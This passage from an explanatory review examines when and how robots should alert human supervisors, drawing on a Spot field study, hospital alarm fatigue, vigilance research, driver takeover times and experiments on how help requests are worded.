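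Training was offline, meaning that the network learned from recorded missions and did not try out alerts on real people. The recordings came from 134 simulated missions in the tunnels of the earlier study, and the researchers added artificial interventions modelled on those of its participants. The network learned to maximise a reward with these parts:

- The robot gets +1 for a step in which it explores new ground and −1 for a step in which it does not.
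- If a person responds to an alert and the explored area then grows by Δ, the reward is 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), which lies between 6 and 11. If the area does not grow, the reward is −1.
- If nobody responds, the reward is +1 if the robot stays stuck, since the alert was justified, and −1 if it gets going by itself.

The second part does not subtract what the robot would have achieved alone, so an alert just before the robot would have freed itself still scores at least 6 if a person steps in and the robot then makes progress. To check that help made a difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without an intervention. On average, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with an intervention.

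They also compared several alert rules in simulation, with artificial operators who always answered immediately. The fixed-threshold rule sent an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| Alert rule | Area with expert-like operators (m²) | Area with novice-like operators (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 199.0 | 189.7 |
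| Thresholds on the two predictions | 218.6 | 205.4 |
| Learned policy, trained without the predictions | 220.2 | 198.6 |
| Full learned policy | 232.0 | 217.0 |

The two predictions improved the policy for both kinds of operator, and looking ahead worked better than setting a threshold on each prediction. None of the rules used ensemble disagreement or a similar measure of the robot's uncertainty. Nobody has directly compared expected usefulness with uncertainty on this task, so the case for preferring expected usefulness rests on the argument about dust and puddles and on the tunnel study.

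### Ten-minute missions with Spot

In the field study, twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised Spot for three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with fixed-threshold alerts and one with alerts from the learned policy. Participants followed the robot on a map and placed waypoints when they thought it needed help. Throughout, they also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected and accept or reject its labels.

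| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| Rated usefulness of alerts | – | 5.21 | 5.29 |

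With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more ground than with fixed thresholds and 19% more than with no alerts. Operator workload was also significantly lower than in either other condition. The differences in recovery time, trust and rated usefulness could be due to chance.

Multiplying the number of alerts by the share that led to progress gives about eight useful alerts per session with fixed thresholds and about seven with the learned policy. The learned policy's advantage in alerts therefore came mostly from sending fewer useless ones, about four per session instead of about nine.

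Even this comparison slightly favours the learned policy. An alert counted as successful only if a person intervened and the robot then made progress before the next alert. Alerts came every 35 seconds on average under fixed thresholds and every 56 seconds under the learned policy, so interventions under fixed thresholds had less time to produce progress. Some of the successful alerts may also have been unnecessary, since the robot sometimes frees itself.

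Fewer useless alerts do not fully explain the extra 82 square metres. The useful alerts may have come when help achieved more, or participants may have had more attention left to step in unprompted. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often participants stepped in without an alert, or how well they checked objects.

About two-thirds of the drop in workload came with the fixed-threshold alerts, even though these interrupted people 17 times in ten minutes. Participants said alerts reduced their need to keep watching the map. Most of the gain in explored area came only with the learned policy. Crude alerts may be enough to reduce an operator's workload, but getting the robot to explore more seems to require better ones.

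Average trust was highest with fixed thresholds. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to understand a rule that reacts to visible trouble, such as a robot standing still. With a learned policy, an operator cannot easily tell why an alert did or did not come.

The study did not measure missed hazards. A policy that sends fewer alerts may also fail more often to send one when the robot needs help, and a few such misses could go unnoticed if the robot still explores a larger area. A miss mostly wastes time on open ground, but it might destroy the robot beside a steep drop.

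### Useless alerts and slower answers

Ten minutes is too short to show what months of useless alerts do to people. Hospitals have the longest experience with them. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* cites research finding that only 10–20% of clinical alarms require any action. Staff exposed to many alarms that require no action come to distrust or ignore the next one, which is called alarm fatigue. The review describes deliberate dismissal as less dangerous than the habit of assuming, without thinking, that an alarm is probably nothing.

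In a survey cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* lists delayed responses and staff turning alarms down or off. This evidence is mostly reports and associations, so it does not show how much of the delay false alarms caused.

A robot's requests for help can easily be as unreliable as hospital alarms. When real dangers are rare, even a sensitive trigger may produce alerts that are right only one time in six, as in the invented example of the glasses. By that standard, the alerts Spot's operators received were reliable under both rules.

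Results from controlled experiments on drivers are more mixed. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* tested warnings that tell drivers to make way for an ambulance or fire engine. Drivers moved over faster at the third warning if the first two had been true than if either had been false. But drivers who had received two false warnings were no slower than those who had received one.

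In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. The paper cites some simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to respond, others in which false alarms made little difference, and one in which they helped. Drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

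If false alarms do reduce responses, a more sensitive trigger can end up preventing fewer failures. Suppose a robot requests help in 80% of dangerous situations and its operator responds in time to 90% of requests. Together they handle 72% of the dangerous situations. If a lower threshold makes the robot request help in 95% of dangerous situations, but the extra needless requests reduce the operator's timely responses to 70%, they handle only 67%. Tests that replay recorded runs, or use a program as the expert, cannot detect this effect because they don't include a person who could tire of answering.

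### Long waits between alerts

Making alerts rarer creates the opposite problem, because people who seldom have to act respond more slowly. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) asked 12 volunteers to supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. The volunteers had to spot significant changes in speed, height, heading or flap position and judge whether each was correct. Changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and they reacted more slowly after longer waits.

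So responses can slow within a minute and a half. Spot's operators received an alert about every minute under the learned policy, but a well-trained robot might ask for help only once an hour. But the volunteers had to notice each change themselves, and a chime would probably have reduced the delay. The result therefore applies most directly to an operator expected to catch hazards the robot misses.

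Attention can also fade as a shift goes on. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites studies of automated driving in which people became worse over time at detecting critical events. It also discusses critics who attribute this kind of decline to the artificial tasks used in laboratories.

The strongest evidence on the critics' side comes from breast-cancer screening. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the work of 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women, about one in a hundred of whom had cancer. The experts' detection rate did not fall as they read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, about two hours' work at the median pace. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false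 alarms.

These experts chose their own pace and made a decision about every woman, whereas a robot's supervisor may have nothing to decide for long periods. Rare hazards may therefore be less of a problem when the person stays active, although the experts' training and the seriousness of the work may matter as much. The random checks that ASkDAgger uses to find confident errors would give an operator decisions to make during the gaps between real problems, but each check would also be another interruption.

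Operators may also take a robot's silence as a sign that all is well. In experiments described in *The message matters*, people searching images for cancers missed more of them when the advice from a computer was "No Recall" than when it was "Recall". A silent robot displays no such message, but an operator who has learned that it usually asks for help when in trouble may also conclude that nothing is wrong. A hazard that the trigger misses would then be more dangerous if the trigger is usually reliable than if nobody trusts it.

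### Time to understand the scene

A person called to help has to work out what is happening. Researchers have studied this most closely in cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. One of those articles covered 520 cases, in which the average time to take control ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. A system designed around the mean gives too little time to the minority of drivers who take much longer.

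In their review, Liang and colleagues recommend warning drivers early enough to cover their expected takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies they compared, the suggested warnings left a buffer of 6.0 seconds on average, on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Researchers often use a seven-second warning, but in one study drivers given that much time still had a poor grasp of the situation. With a much longer warning, a driver who sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm.

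Drivers can also take the wheel before they understand what is happening on the road. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes an experiment with 97 people in two driving simulators. They read, ate or used a phone until the car asked them to take over. On average they took over within three to five seconds, but individual times ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds. The rules for the first self-driving system of this kind approved in the UK allow ten seconds.

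Some of the quick takeovers were poor. At one of the two sites, only 12% of people playing a game on a handheld phone completely stopped playing before they drove. Participants also rarely checked their mirrors. In an earlier experiment that the report cites, people needed 7 to 20 seconds to reconstruct the layout of traffic on a three-lane road, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other vehicles were moving relative to their own. A car at 68 miles per hour covers about 600 metres in 20 seconds.

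Remote operators may find this even harder. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that what is known about drivers inside a car does not simply carry over to people who control it from elsewhere. They call for interfaces that give remote operators a stronger sense of being in the vehicle.

A monitor on a fast-moving robot may give only a fraction of a second's warning, which is far shorter than these times, so a request for help can prevent the failure only if the robot can stop safely and wait. Spot could stand still, and on average it was exploring again 11 to 14 seconds after an alert.

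When operators are slow to understand the scene, each switch of control also takes longer. If an operator needs 20 seconds to understand it, ThriftyDAgger's few long interventions are a better choice than SafeDAgger's many short ones.

The recordings that trained Spot's policy contain none of this delay, because participants in the tunnel study had watched the robot from the start. Even so, the policy's predictions of helpfulness in the field study averaged 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the measured 0.65. People checking photographs beside the map evidently kept enough awareness for the predictions to hold. Someone called from another room might not, and the policy could then overestimate how much that person can help.

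### What the helper needs to know

Understanding also depends on what the request tells the person. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, tested this in a browser game with 240 participants. Some played the robot and wrote a single request for help. Others had to act on it, for example by driving the robot to a hidden goal, connecting two of its parts or fetching an object. Informed helpers could see labels for the controls, parts or rooms, while uninformed helpers did the same task without them. Helpers could not ask questions back.

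On the 321 requests that both kinds of helper received, informed helpers succeeded 76.9% of the time and uninformed helpers 60.1%, although the people who wrote the requests knew that some helpers might lack the labels. This gap is less certain across helpers than across requests, because a comparison of each helper's overall success rate fell just short of statistical significance. Uninformed helpers also reported a higher workload (47.4 compared with 37.7).

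Wording mattered most when helpers had to connect two parts. The parts had invented names, such as "Vornak", that an uninformed helper could not work out.

| How the request identified the parts | Requests | Success, informed | Success, uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 19 | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Name and appearance | 43 | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Appearance only | 43 | 85.7% | 68.8% |

A request such as "reconnect the Vornak" would look excellent in a test with the robot's own engineers but be useless to almost anyone else. In these figures, informed helpers did no worse when the request also gave the part's colour and shape. The writers chose their own wording, so those who described the parts may also have written clearer requests in other ways.

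In the object-fetching task, the difference between informed and uninformed helpers was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Uninformed helpers could learn a room's name by entering it, so they could recover some of what the request left out. A robot that can send only a short message should therefore tell the helper what they cannot discover by looking around.

Language models wrote usable requests, but uninformed helpers still did worse with them than informed helpers. Ekpo and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 write 24 requests. With these, informed helpers succeeded in 73.9% of trials and uninformed helpers in 57.5%. The models wrote one message for both audiences, and the researchers did not test whether the models would do better if told who would read it.

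If a robot's request names a part that helpers cannot identify, they will usually fail. A policy that learns how useful people are, like the one on Spot, could then learn to stop asking in that situation, even though helpers might have succeeded if the request had described the part.
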